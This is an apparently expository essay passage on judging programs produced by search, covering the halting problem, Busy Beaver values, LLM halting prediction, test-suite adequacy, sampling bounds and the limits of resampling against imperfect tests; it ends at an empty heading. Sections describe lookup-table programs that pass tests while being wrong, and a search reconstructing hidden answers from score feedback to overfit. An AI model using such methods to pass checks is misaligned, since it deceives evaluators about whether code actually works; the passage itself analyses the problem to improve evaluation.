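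The proof considers the smallest number that no program of S bits prints within T steps. If a much faster method existed, a short program could apply it to 1, 2, 3 and so on until it found this number, then print it. That program would have at most S bits and finish within T steps, which is a contradiction. The theorem covers only the worst case, and a polynomial factor can be large, so reading the code might still make an evaluator thousands of times faster on the programs it encounters in practice.

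### Static analysers

A *static analyser* examines a program's text without running it. It is *sound* if its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong, and it can stay sound by answering "unknown" whenever it finds no proof. To prove that a loop ends, it can look for a *ranking function*, a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot drop below zero. In the program that subtracts 2 until it reaches 0, the current value is a ranking function for even inputs. To prove that a loop never ends, it can look for a set of states the program cannot leave, such as the odd numbers in the same example.

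An analyser can therefore reveal facts about a particular program that no number of runs could. This does not contradict the Rice–Shapiro theorem, which concerns procedures that confirm a property for every program that has it. An analyser may give different answers for two programs with identical behaviour if one is written in a way that hides the ranking function.

Some successful tools give up a little soundness in exchange for fewer "unknown" answers. PROTON won the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for software verification tools. It proves that a program runs forever by finding loop states that recur. If it finds none, it may answer "halts" based on checks that are highly reliable but do not prove that the program halts.

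### Language models as predictors

Language models can also guess what a program does from its text, and training improves their guesses. *CWM* (2025) tested this on models with 8 billion parameters by adding step-by-step records of running Python programs to the training data. On CruxEval, a test built from short Python functions, the share of outputs predicted correctly rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the model still got about a quarter of them wrong, and running such functions gives the right output almost at once.

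Predicting whether a program halts is more useful, because running the program may never reveal the answer. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About two-thirds of the programs halt on all inputs, and the rest run forever on at least one input. A model could answer "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". If it answered "does not halt", it also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. A separate tool then checked the witness.

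The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct "halts" earns 2 points and "unknown" earns none, but a "halts" for a program that can run forever loses 32 points. Answering "halts" therefore raises the expected score only if the model is more than 94% sure. A correct "does not halt" earns 1 point if the witness is valid, and an incorrect one loses 16.

GPT-5 did best, with F1 scores of 0.98 on halting programs and 0.97 on non-halting ones. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. These scores imply that GPT-5 answered wrongly or "unknown" on roughly 2% to 3% of the programs. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 0.90 and 0.78, which implies that it did so on about 15%.

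Sultan and colleagues also asked each model ten times and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's competition score from 225 to 2,895, although it answered "unknown" for 23% of the programs. Under the same rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind PROTON. The comparison with the tools is rough because the models ran outside the competition and used different computing resources.

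The models were much worse at proving their answers. Only 41% of GPT-5's correct "does not halt" answers came with a valid witness. An evaluator that accepted such answers only with a checked witness would reject the wrong ones, but also more than half of the right ones. It may help to use a simpler format, in which the model states the exact condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated this condition correctly in 87% of attempts and produced a correct graph in 80%. On another 40 programs, whose conditions involved products or squares, it stated the condition correctly in 77% of attempts.

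All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. But they will probably still do worse on longer programs, as these models did, and on programs that run several threads at once, where GPT-5's errors were concentrated.

### Why a search finds the predictor's mistakes

An error rate of 2% or 3% is compatible with the undecidability of halting. The theorem establishes that every predictor fails on some program, but not how common such programs are. The proof constructs a program that contains a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of the prediction. For a language model, this program would have to include the whole model, and nobody would expect to find it in a collection of C programs. Sultan and colleagues note that SV-COMP's programs come from community contributions and were not chosen to be adversarial. Renaming the functions and variables did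 not change the models' performance, but the study did not test programs rewritten to mislead them.

A search can produce a very different mix of programs. Suppose it generates 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are correct, and a predictor judges both correct and incorrect programs with 98% accuracy. The predictor will approve about 10 correct programs and about 200 incorrect ones, so about 95% of its approvals are wrong. This happens because correct programs are rare, even if the candidates have no tendency to fool the predictor.

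Selection then compounds the predictor's errors. The programs that score well produce the next generation, and many of their descendants inherit the features that caused those errors. If a predictor wrongly classifies a certain kind of loop as halting, programs with that loop will score well and multiply. This happens even if the search uses only the predictor's scores and no information about how it works.

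A result in complexity theory concerns satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. If no fast randomized algorithm solves every case, then for each fast algorithm that attempts the problem, there is a fast way to generate formulas on which that algorithm does badly. Hard cases therefore need not be rare or slow to produce, though the result does not show that an ordinary search will come across them.

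A search can still benefit from a fallible predictor if it uses the predictions only to choose which candidates to run first. If the predictor overrates a bad program, the search wastes one run and then uses the test results to decide whether to keep the program. However, the search may never run a good program that the predictor underrates.

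## Do the theorems matter for real computers and ordinary programs?

Someone who runs program searches could object that the theorems don't matter in practice. They assume unlimited memory, but every real computer has a fixed amount. They also concern runs of any length, but nobody waits forever, and a sorting program that needs a thousand years is as useless as one that never stops. If users will give a program ten seconds, they care about its capped fitness at ten seconds, which an evaluator can compute. The proofs also rely on contrived programs that contain their own checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, raise the possibility that the difficult cases are rare, so that some algorithm could give the right answer for most programs.

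### Finite memory

Everything would be decidable in principle if memory were bounded, as Valmari (2013) notes in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*. A computer's state is the contents of its whole memory, including the record of which instruction comes next. If a program returns to an earlier state without receiving new input, it will repeat the same steps forever. On a machine with M possible states, a run therefore halts within M steps or not at all. An evaluator can detect a repeat without storing past states by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and checking whether they later reach the same state at the same time.

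The trouble is that M doubles with every extra bit of memory. One kilobyte holds 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A program that passed through all of them at a billion a second would take more than 10²⁴⁴⁹ years.

Running a program until its state repeats can be impractical even if it stores only one number. An example is the program that keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0. If it stores its value in 32 bits and wraps around at the lowest number, then on the input 7 it returns to 7 after 2³¹ subtractions, which takes about two seconds at a billion subtractions a second. With 64 bits it needs 2⁶³ subtractions, or about 292 years. The proof that it never reaches 0 from 7 is equally short in both cases, because subtracting 2 keeps odd numbers odd, even when the value wraps around.

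Testing every input is limited by the same growth. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which an evaluator running a billion tests a second could try in about four seconds. Trying all 2⁶⁴ pairs of such integers would take 585 years, as in the earlier example. A million processors would cut that to about five hours, but adding a third integer would raise it to 2.5 million years. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for some small functions, where it removes sampling error completely, but not for a program that reads a list or a file.

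### Predicting a run that has a time limit

An evaluator can always find out whether p halts on x within t steps by running it, but long limits would matter little if there were a faster way to get the answer, as there often is for particular programs. For example, one subtraction gives the number of steps taken by the program that finds the larger of two numbers by counting up from −2,147,483,648.

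No method gives such a shortcut for all programs. Suppose that a checker B could always determine whether a program halts within t steps, using at most t/2 steps itself when t is large. We could then write a program q that takes a program p and a number t, and runs B to check whether p halts within t steps when given p and t. If B outputs "yes", q loops forever, and if B outputs "no", q halts at once. When q runs on its own text and a large t, B finishes within t/2 steps, and q needs only a few more to act on the result. So q halts well within t steps if B outputs "no" and never halts if B outputs "yes", which makes B wrong in both cases.

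The argument works with any fraction below one in place of one half, so for some programs any correct checker needs nearly as long as the run itself. In general, then, an evaluator that sets a time limit must be prepared to spend about that much time checking a program.

### The longest run that halts

Since nobody can compute a sufficient limit for each program, an evaluator might instead choose a very generous one for all programs of a given size. A sufficient limit always exists, because only finitely many programs have that size, so those that halt have a maximum running time.

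Tibor Radó studied this longest run in 1962, using Turing machines with n states. Such a machine moves along a tape of 0s and 1s. At each step, its current state and the symbol under its head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The *Busy Beaver function* S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when it starts on a tape of all 0s.

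Suppose an evaluator runs every n-state machine for at most T(n) steps, where T is a computable function. If T(n) were at least S(n) for every n, these runs would show whether each machine ever halts, which would solve the halting problem. So every computable limit is too short for some n. In fact, S grows faster than any computable function, so beyond some size the limit is too short for every n.

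| States | Longest run that halts, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine in 1989, but for decades nobody could prove that no other machine runs longer and still halts. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) gave a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. They wrote a series of programs that each recognise one kind of endless behaviour. Most of these programs look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine cannot leave, and in which it never halts. The programs could not decide thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen eventually repeats itself, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which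 is too many to simulate directly.

For six states, only a lower bound is known. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page gives the current record, 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10)), which the contributor mxdys set in June 2025. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. In the record, 10↑↑8.10 is a tower of slightly more than eight 10s. Its value is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the universe has far too few atoms to write out even the much smaller 2022 record with one digit on each atom.

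On 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines remained undecided, even after 10¹³ simulated steps each. One of them, Antihydra, halts only if repeatedly applying a simple arithmetic rule ever produces a certain pattern. Mathematicians generally find such questions very hard.

Slightly larger machines can express famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A 748-state machine halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If they don't, those axioms cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

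Programs that defeat a time limit can be short and natural. For example, a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture takes only a few lines in an ordinary language. But the Busy Beaver results don't show whether time limits often fail, because S(n) describes only the most extreme machine of each size, and 13 out of 181 million five-state machines is a tiny share.

### How often a limit misjudges

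Calude and Stay, in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, begin with a toy machine that has only eight programs, the strings of three bits. Two of the programs halt at step 1, and four others halt at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16. The remaining two never halt. Here is what an evaluator would see under various limits:

| Limit in steps | Programs that have halted | Still running | Of those, will halt later |
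|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Only two of the six programs that halt do so within 5 steps. If the evaluator stopped there and assumed that every unfinished program runs forever, it would be wrong about the other four. With a limit of 16 steps, it would be right about all six, but the runs wouldn't show that the limit was long enough.

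Calude and Stay's theorem about programs of any length sounds much more encouraging. For any number k, one can compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability of less than 1/2ᵏ of ever halting. T only needs to exceed k by a constant that depends on the machine.

Calude and Stay, however, define this probability by drawing a program at random and separately drawing a running time from a distribution fixed in advance, so it is not a share of programs. In their main example, the probability of time i shrinks at least as fast as 1/2ⁱ. Valmari observes that the bound follows simply because late times have so little weight. On the toy machine, giving each time i a weight of 1/2ⁱ would leave 1/32, or about 3%, for all times after step 5. The risk of stopping at step 5 would then seem to be at most about 3%, although four of the six unfinished programs go on to halt.

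Calude and Stay defend their assumption by showing that late halting times are unusual numbers. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, t can be described briefly as the number of steps that program takes. Most large numbers have no short description, so above roughly 2²ᴺ, the share of numbers that can be halting times of N-bit programs falls towards zero. But many programs could still halt late, because they could share the few possible halting times. Calude and Stay also concede that their thresholds are far too long to be practical for most interesting conjectures, whose programs have more than 100 bits. At 100 bits, 2²ᴺ is more than 10⁶⁰.

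Bienvenu and colleagues count programs instead of weighting times. They consider all programs of up to n bits and ask how long one must wait until those that are still running but will eventually halt make up only 1/2ᵏ of the total. The wait is roughly the longest halting time of any program of k bits. Repeatedly halving the remaining share therefore requires waiting times that grow like a Busy Beaver function, and no computable rule gives the waiting time for each k. The result leaves out constants that depend on the programming language, so it does not give the waiting time for, say, a share of 1% in Python.

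### Random programs

Whether most programs are easy to judge depends heavily on the language. Langdon and Poli (2005), in *On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes*, ran random programs on T7, a minimal computer they designed for genetic programming. The share that halted fell towards zero as the programs grew. Calude and Stay cite an estimate by Langdon and Poli that about N^(−1/2) of the programs of length N halt on one such machine, which is 10% at length 100 and 1% at length 10,000. A likely reason is that a long random program contains many jumps, and one of them eventually leads back into code that has already run.

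For programs of length 10,000, an evaluator could answer "never halts" without looking at the program and be right 99% of the time, but it would be wrong about every program that halts, including every useful one. Langdon and Poli (2006), in *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, conclude that at most a vanishingly small fraction of such programs are usable solutions.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, prove the strongest result in favour of the objection. They give a fast procedure for Turing machines whose tape has a left end, and the share of n-state machines for which it correctly decides halting approaches 100% as n grows. The procedure runs a machine for at most n steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or its head falls off the left end of the tape before any state repeats.

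The head falls off the tape in almost every case. When n is large, a random machine is very likely to enter a new state at each of its first steps. In a new state it is equally likely to move left or right, so the head moves at random, starting from the leftmost cell. Half the machines fall off at the first step and another eighth at the third. George Pólya proved that a random walk of this kind eventually falls off with probability 1. So the procedure succeeds because almost all of these machines crash before they compute anything interesting.

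Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that the proof fails for tapes that are infinite in both directions, and they call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. Bienvenu and colleagues still list the two-way case as an open question. Hamkins and Miasnikov can show only a weaker result for every model, which is that about 13.5% of large random machines contain no instruction that leads to the halt state, so it is easy to see that they never halt.

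Valmari describes results like the one for one-way tapes as "an anomaly stealing the result" and illustrates this with an artificial language that runs a text as C++ if the first half consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. One can write any C++ program in this language, yet a checker that only counts spaces would be right about whether nearly all texts halt. Real C++ has a similar anomaly, because almost all long strings of characters fail to compile. If each of those strings counted as a program that does nothing, the halting problem would be easy for almost all "programs".

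### Hard programs that do not disappear

The hard cases remain even when Valmari removes these anomalies by considering only C++ programs that compile and have no comments, together with their input files. Valmari proves that for any sound checker that always gives an answer, even if only "don't know", the share of "don't know" answers among all program–input pairs of a given total size stays above some positive constant once the size is large enough.

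The proof uses a C++ program P that reads its input as a number x. Among all pairs of a program and an input with the same total size as P and its input, x is a guess at how many halt even though the checker returns "don't know" for them. P counts the pairs of this size that the checker correctly reports as halting, and adds x. It then runs all pairs of this size side by side and halts once that many have halted. If x were correct, P would halt only after every halting pair had finished, including P with the input x. P would then have finished simulating its own run before that run ended, which is impossible because a simulated run takes at least as long as the real one. Every guess that fits into the input is therefore wrong, so the true number of halting pairs for which the checker returns "don't know" is too large to fit.

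Bienvenu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for checkers that may also give wrong answers. It holds for every *optimal* language, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. Let H be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could run all these programs until H of them had halted, collect the outputs, and print a string that none of them prints. Such a string has no description of n bits or fewer, so H takes about n bits to describe. Suppose a checker were wrong about at most one program in 2ᵈ. Counting its "halts" answers would give H with an error of at most about 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, and a correction of about n − d bits, plus a short record of d, would give H exactly. If d were large, this would describe H in far fewer than the roughly n bits it needs, so the checker's share of errors cannot fall to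 zero as n grows.

These proofs show that hard programs don't disappear as programs get longer, but hard programs could still be very rare. Valmari's theorem guarantees a share of only 1/256ˢ⁺¹, where s is the size of P in bytes, and P contains the whole checker. If P had 1,000 bytes, the guaranteed share would be less than one in 10²⁴¹⁰. The actual share may be much larger, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. It also makes no sense to ask what share of C++ programs typically halts, because Valmari shows that for pairs of a program and an input, this share never converges as the size grows.

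### The programs that a search produces

All these results treat every program of a given size as equally likely, but a search favors some programs over others. Genetic programming breeds from programs that scored well, which must have finished at least some of their tests in time. A language model imitates code that people wrote to do a job. In both cases, endless loops should be much less common than Langdon and Poli's estimate suggests. But a search may also concentrate on programs that are extremely rare among random ones. If the task is to find a mathematical object, for example, many candidates will be loops that stop only when they find it, and determining whether they halt may be as hard as determining whether the object exists.

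The objection is therefore strongest on deadlines. If the evaluator allows as much time as the users will, a program that runs over has failed by the users' own standard, whether or not it would have halted later. Many searches cannot allow that much time, because they score thousands or even millions of candidates, so they have to stop each run much sooner than a user would. Stopping early loses some correct answers. This loss is called truncation error, and neither finite memory nor the rarity of hard programs puts a useful bound on it.

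An evaluator can look for this loss by giving a sample of the unfinished programs more time, but this reveals only the programs that halt within the extra time. On Calude and Stay's toy machine, raising the limit from 5 steps to 10 would reveal one of the four halting programs that the first limit missed, and the other three would still look like endless loops.

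## What does passing a finite test suite show?

Even when a program finishes every test well within the time limit, the evaluator has seen its output on only some inputs. Logic alone gives almost no information about the rest, because for any finite suite there are infinitely many programs that pass every test and fail elsewhere. The simplest is a lookup table. Take the task of returning the larger of two whole numbers, with the earlier test inputs (1,2), (3,9) and (0,5):

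```
def table(a, b):
    answers = {(1, 2): 2, (3, 9): 9, (0, 5): 5}
    return answers.get((a, b), -1)
```

This program passes all three tests and is wrong on nearly every other pair. Replacing −1 with −2, −3 and so on gives infinitely many more such programs, and a longer table would pass a longer suite. A correct program changed to give a wrong answer on just one pair outside the suite is much harder to catch. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs, "but never their absence".

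### Choosing tests to suit the program

A tester who reads the program first can choose better tests, such as a pair that is not in the table above. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests *reliable* for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a finite reliable set. If the program is wrong on the input 7, the test 7 alone is reliable, and if the program is correct, even the empty set is. But a tester must find such a set without already knowing whether the program is correct, and Howden proved that no procedure can do this for all programs.

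This follows from the halting problem. For any machine M, the earlier program always halts, and it is correct on every input if and only if M never halts. If a procedure could produce a reliable set of tests for this program, an evaluator could run them and compare the outputs with f(x). All the outputs would match if and only if the program was correct, so the evaluator would find out whether M ever halts.

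In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked for a criterion for deciding when a program has passed enough tests to rule out errors. Zhu and colleagues report that after Howden's proof, researchers moved from ideal criteria to practical approximations. One approximation is to run every path through the program's code. Howden identified classes of programs and errors for which this is reliable, but it can fail on very simple programs. The program "Return the second number" has only one path, and the test (1,2) covers it without revealing the mistake. *Program Testing and Conditional Correctness* (1976), a report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, shows that testing all paths is insufficient and highly redundant.

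### Correctness relative to a set of alternatives

A tester learns more from tests by knowing which other programs are possible. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, Bergadano and Gunetti use a second notion of a good test set, which Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin published in 1982. A test set is *adequate* for a program, relative to a set of alternatives, if every alternative that behaves differently from the program on some input also gives a different output on at least one of the tests. If at least one of the alternatives is correct, an adequate set is also reliable.

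Suppose a program for the larger-number task can only return the first number, the second, the larger or the smaller. Then two tests are enough to show that it is correct. The input (1,2) rules out the first number and the smaller, and (9,3) rules out the second. The lookup table would pass both tests if it contained them, but it is not one of the four possibilities.

*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (Martin, 1976) proves that finitely many tests can always establish whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. It is enough to test one input on which the programs disagree for each pair that isn't equivalent. The paper also shows that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of programs, which is about 20 for a million programs if the logarithm is to base 2. In the worst case, each of the other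 999,999 programs differs from the correct one on a single input of its own, and ruling them all out takes 999,999 tests.

Knowing that a finite adequate test set exists does not provide a way to find it. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) observe in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a procedure for generating adequate tests would also decide whether the program is equivalent to any given alternative, because one could run both on the tests and compare the results. No procedure can decide equivalence for programs in general, so the alternatives must come from a more manageable class.

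Bergadano and Gunetti generate tests by looking for an alternative program that agrees with the one being tested on all the tests so far. They then search for an input on which the two differ, add it to the tests, and repeat until no different alternative remains. If the two programs were equivalent, the search for a differing input would never end, so their implementation stops searching after a time limit.

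Finitely many tests can sometimes distinguish a program from infinitely many alternatives. Budd and colleagues study LISP programs that only take nested lists apart and join the pieces in a new arrangement. If all the elements of the input are different, the output shows where each piece came from. They prove that one such test separates a program from every other program in the class, as long as the programs are defined on that input and do no redundant work. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, considers only control structures with finitely many states. If two such machines with m and n states behave differently, they do so on some input sequence shorter than m + n, so a tester who knows a limit on the number of states needs only finitely many tests.

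For ordinary software, Budd and colleagues rely on the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which holds that a program is either correct or a small change away from a correct one. This is plausible for experienced human programmers but much less so for genetic programming, whose blind edits can produce candidates far from any correct program.

### How many random tests are enough?

An evaluator who accepts a small share of errors and a small risk of being misled can use statistics in place of some of this knowledge about the alternatives. Suppose the evaluator fixes a set H of candidates and then draws n tests independently from D, the distribution of inputs in use. A candidate is *bad* if its capped fitness is below 1 − ε, where ε is the share of errors the evaluator will tolerate.

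A bad candidate passes one random test with a probability below 1 − ε, so it passes all n with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With |H| candidates, therefore,

$$\Pr[\text{some bad candidate passes all } n \text{ tests}] \;\le\; |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

If the evaluator wants this probability to be at most δ, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

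$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the results for ε = 1% and δ = 5%:

| Candidates in H | Natural logarithm of their number | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 0 | about 300 |
| 1,000 programs | 6.9 | about 990 |
| A million programs | 13.8 | about 1,700 |
| All 1,000-bit programs | 693 | about 69,600 |
| All 8,000-bit programs | 5,545 | about 555,000 |

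After 1,700 tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no program with a capped fitness below 99% has passed them all, even if the evaluator tried a million programs. The same holds for true fitness, because it is never lower than capped fitness.

Extra candidates require few additional tests, because the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. By contrast, reducing the tolerated error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the number needed for a single program from 300 to about three million. No finite number of random tests brings the tolerated rate down to zero.

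The formula applies to programs that pass every test, but many searches keep programs that pass only some. Estimating the capped fitness of all candidates to within ε takes more tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) tests are enough, which is about 87,500 for a million candidates at the same ε and δ.

This reasoning comes from statistical learning theory, where the sampling error is called the *generalization gap*. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a restricted class of candidates. Without that restriction, H would contain a lookup table for every possible suite, the logarithm of its size would be infinite, and no number of tests would be enough.

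### Short programs cannot memorise long lists

A limit on program length is one such restriction. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) applies the formula to programs of at most L symbols. An alphabet of k symbols allows about kᴸ such programs, so the number of tests needed grows in proportion to L ln k.

A short program cannot store many unrelated answers. Suppose the correct answers to 1,100 yes-or-no tests came from coin tosses. There are 2¹¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so the chance that at least one of these programs fits the list is less than 1 in 2⁹⁹. A program much shorter than the list it reproduces must therefore use some pattern in the answers.

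A program may capture a pattern that holds in the tests but not in the whole task. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers, the very short program "return the second number" passes any number of tests in which the second number is larger. Drawing tests at random from D protects against this, because a pattern that holds throughout a large random sample probably holds for most of D.

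This protection is weak for ordinary software. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of code. According to the table, a program of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, needs 555,000 tests, more than most evaluators could write or run. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, though, and a program that passes far fewer tests may well be correct.

Giving likely programs more weight can improve the bound. Each program p gets a weight π(p) before the tests are drawn, and the weights add up to at most 1. The same argument works with ln(1/π(p)) in place of ln|H|. A language model's probabilities can serve as weights. If the model gives a 1,000-character program a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the number of tests required falls from 555,000 to about 7,200. The weights must not depend on the tests, so the tests must not appear in the model's training data or prompt.

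A language model can also make the search feasible. Trying every program in order of length takes exponentially many attempts, so *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* uses a model to propose candidates and then selects among them by how well they fit the examples.

### Repeated feedback from the same tests

The formula requires H to be fixed before the evaluator draws the tests. A search that uses its scores to choose which programs to try next does not meet this condition, so H must include every program the search could have tried if the scores had been different.

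Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates and checks after each one whether it scored higher than the one before. Each check has two possible results, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each sequence may lead to a different final program. There could therefore be as many final programs as there are 1,000-bit texts, and the formula again gives 69,600 tests.

Far fewer tests are needed, about 990, if the search receives only a yes or no on whether each candidate passed every test, and stops at the first yes. Every reply before the last is "no", so the search can try only one sequence of candidates, and H contains only 1,000 programs.

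More detailed feedback allows a search to reconstruct the answers. If a search has the inputs of 300 yes-or-no tests and receives each candidate's total score, it can change one answer at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. After about 300 candidates, it can produce a lookup table that passes every test but does no better than a coin toss on other inputs. A program *overfits* when it passes the tests used for selection but fails on other inputs that the specification covers. Genetic programming isn't designed to reconstruct the answers, but it can drift toward overfitting because it repeatedly keeps higher-scoring programs.

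The formula for one program applies again if the evaluator draws new tests after the search has finished. About 300 are then enough to check the final program, which is why evaluators keep some tests hidden from the search.

### The share of passing programs that are correct

The formula bounds the chance that at least one bad program passes. The chance that a given passing program is correct also depends on how common correct programs are. Suppose the same search has 10 correct programs among 10,000 candidates, and each wrong one has a 1% chance of passing all the tests. About 100 wrong programs then pass along with the 10 correct ones, so a passing program has only about a 9% chance of being correct.

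In general, let c be the share of candidates that are correct and w the chance that a wrong one passes. If correct programs always pass, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}] = \frac{c}{c + w(1-c)}$$

With w at 1%, a passing program is correct 92% of the time if one candidate in ten is correct, and about half the time if one in a hundred is. A suite that is good enough for an easy task can therefore be too weak for a hard one, where fewer candidates are correct.

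For 95% of the passing programs in the example to be correct, the evaluator would need to reduce w from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 19,000. The number of tests this takes depends on how often the wrong programs give the right output. If each is right on half of all inputs, 15 random tests are enough. If each is right on 99% of inputs, it takes about 980.

The number of attempts before a success is therefore evidence about whether that success is genuine. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this point about language models that solve mathematics problems. If a model fails repeatedly before producing an answer that passes the checker, the problem is probably hard for the model, so the answer is more likely to be a false positive. When human experts re-examined passing answers, they found a higher share of false positives on problems that had needed more attempts.

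### The limits of repeated sampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that imperfect tests put a ceiling on how well a weak language model can do by writing programs until one passes, a method people had hoped would let it match a strong model. More samples make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

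The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. A program was accepted if it passed the original tests, and counted as correct if it also passed a much larger suite for the same task. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited samples, some models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

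Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong programs. When a correct program earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing was free. Each model solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

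These models are now old, and the results came from tests that humans had written for simple tasks, but the ceiling is a mathematical fact that applies to newer models too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct program after N independent attempts, if the system picks at random among those that pass. When correct programs always pass, it is

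$$\Pr[\text{success after } N] = \frac{c}{q}\Big(1 - (1-q)^N\Big), \qquad q = c + w(1-c)$$

Here q is the chance that a candidate passes. The factor in large brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and c/q is the chance that a passing candidate is correct. The numbers from the example, c = 0.1% and w = 1%, give the following results:

| Attempts | Success with perfect tests | Success with these tests |
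|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

With few attempts, the imperfect tests do almost as well as perfect ones. The ceiling becomes visible only with more attempts, so a small trial can easily mislead. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that success with many attempts is generally impossible to predict from success with few. Iyengar gets useful forecasts by also measuring, on a small labelled sample, how often the checker accepts wrong answers. With a simulated checker, forecasts from 32 samples per task missed the success rate at up to 8,192 samples by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. With real tests on programming-contest problems, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points.

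Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often. On HumanEval, the share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. The finding is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. Suppose that a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 15% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's. Because w varies between models, an evaluator can't measure it once and reuse it for the next model.

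Imperfect checking need not be a serious obstacle. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes an agent that writes several fixes for a software bug and picks one using a model that simulates running the tests. The simulator is wrong about roughly a quarter of the attempts, yet the agent solved almost as many bugs as it would have with a perfect selector. A selector's mistakes matter little on bugs for which nearly all the candidates are right or nearly all are wrong.

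Another approach is to raise c instead of lowering w. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026), a language model invents practice problems related to the target problem and is trained on them before it attempts the target. The training never uses the target's own tests. On competition problems that the untrained model solved less than 70% of the time, the method beat sampling and filtering with every set of tests they tried, and by more when the tests were weaker. With no tests, the share of correct programs rose by 35 percentage points. The method did not help when the untrained model almost never found a correct answer.

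### When the assumptions fail

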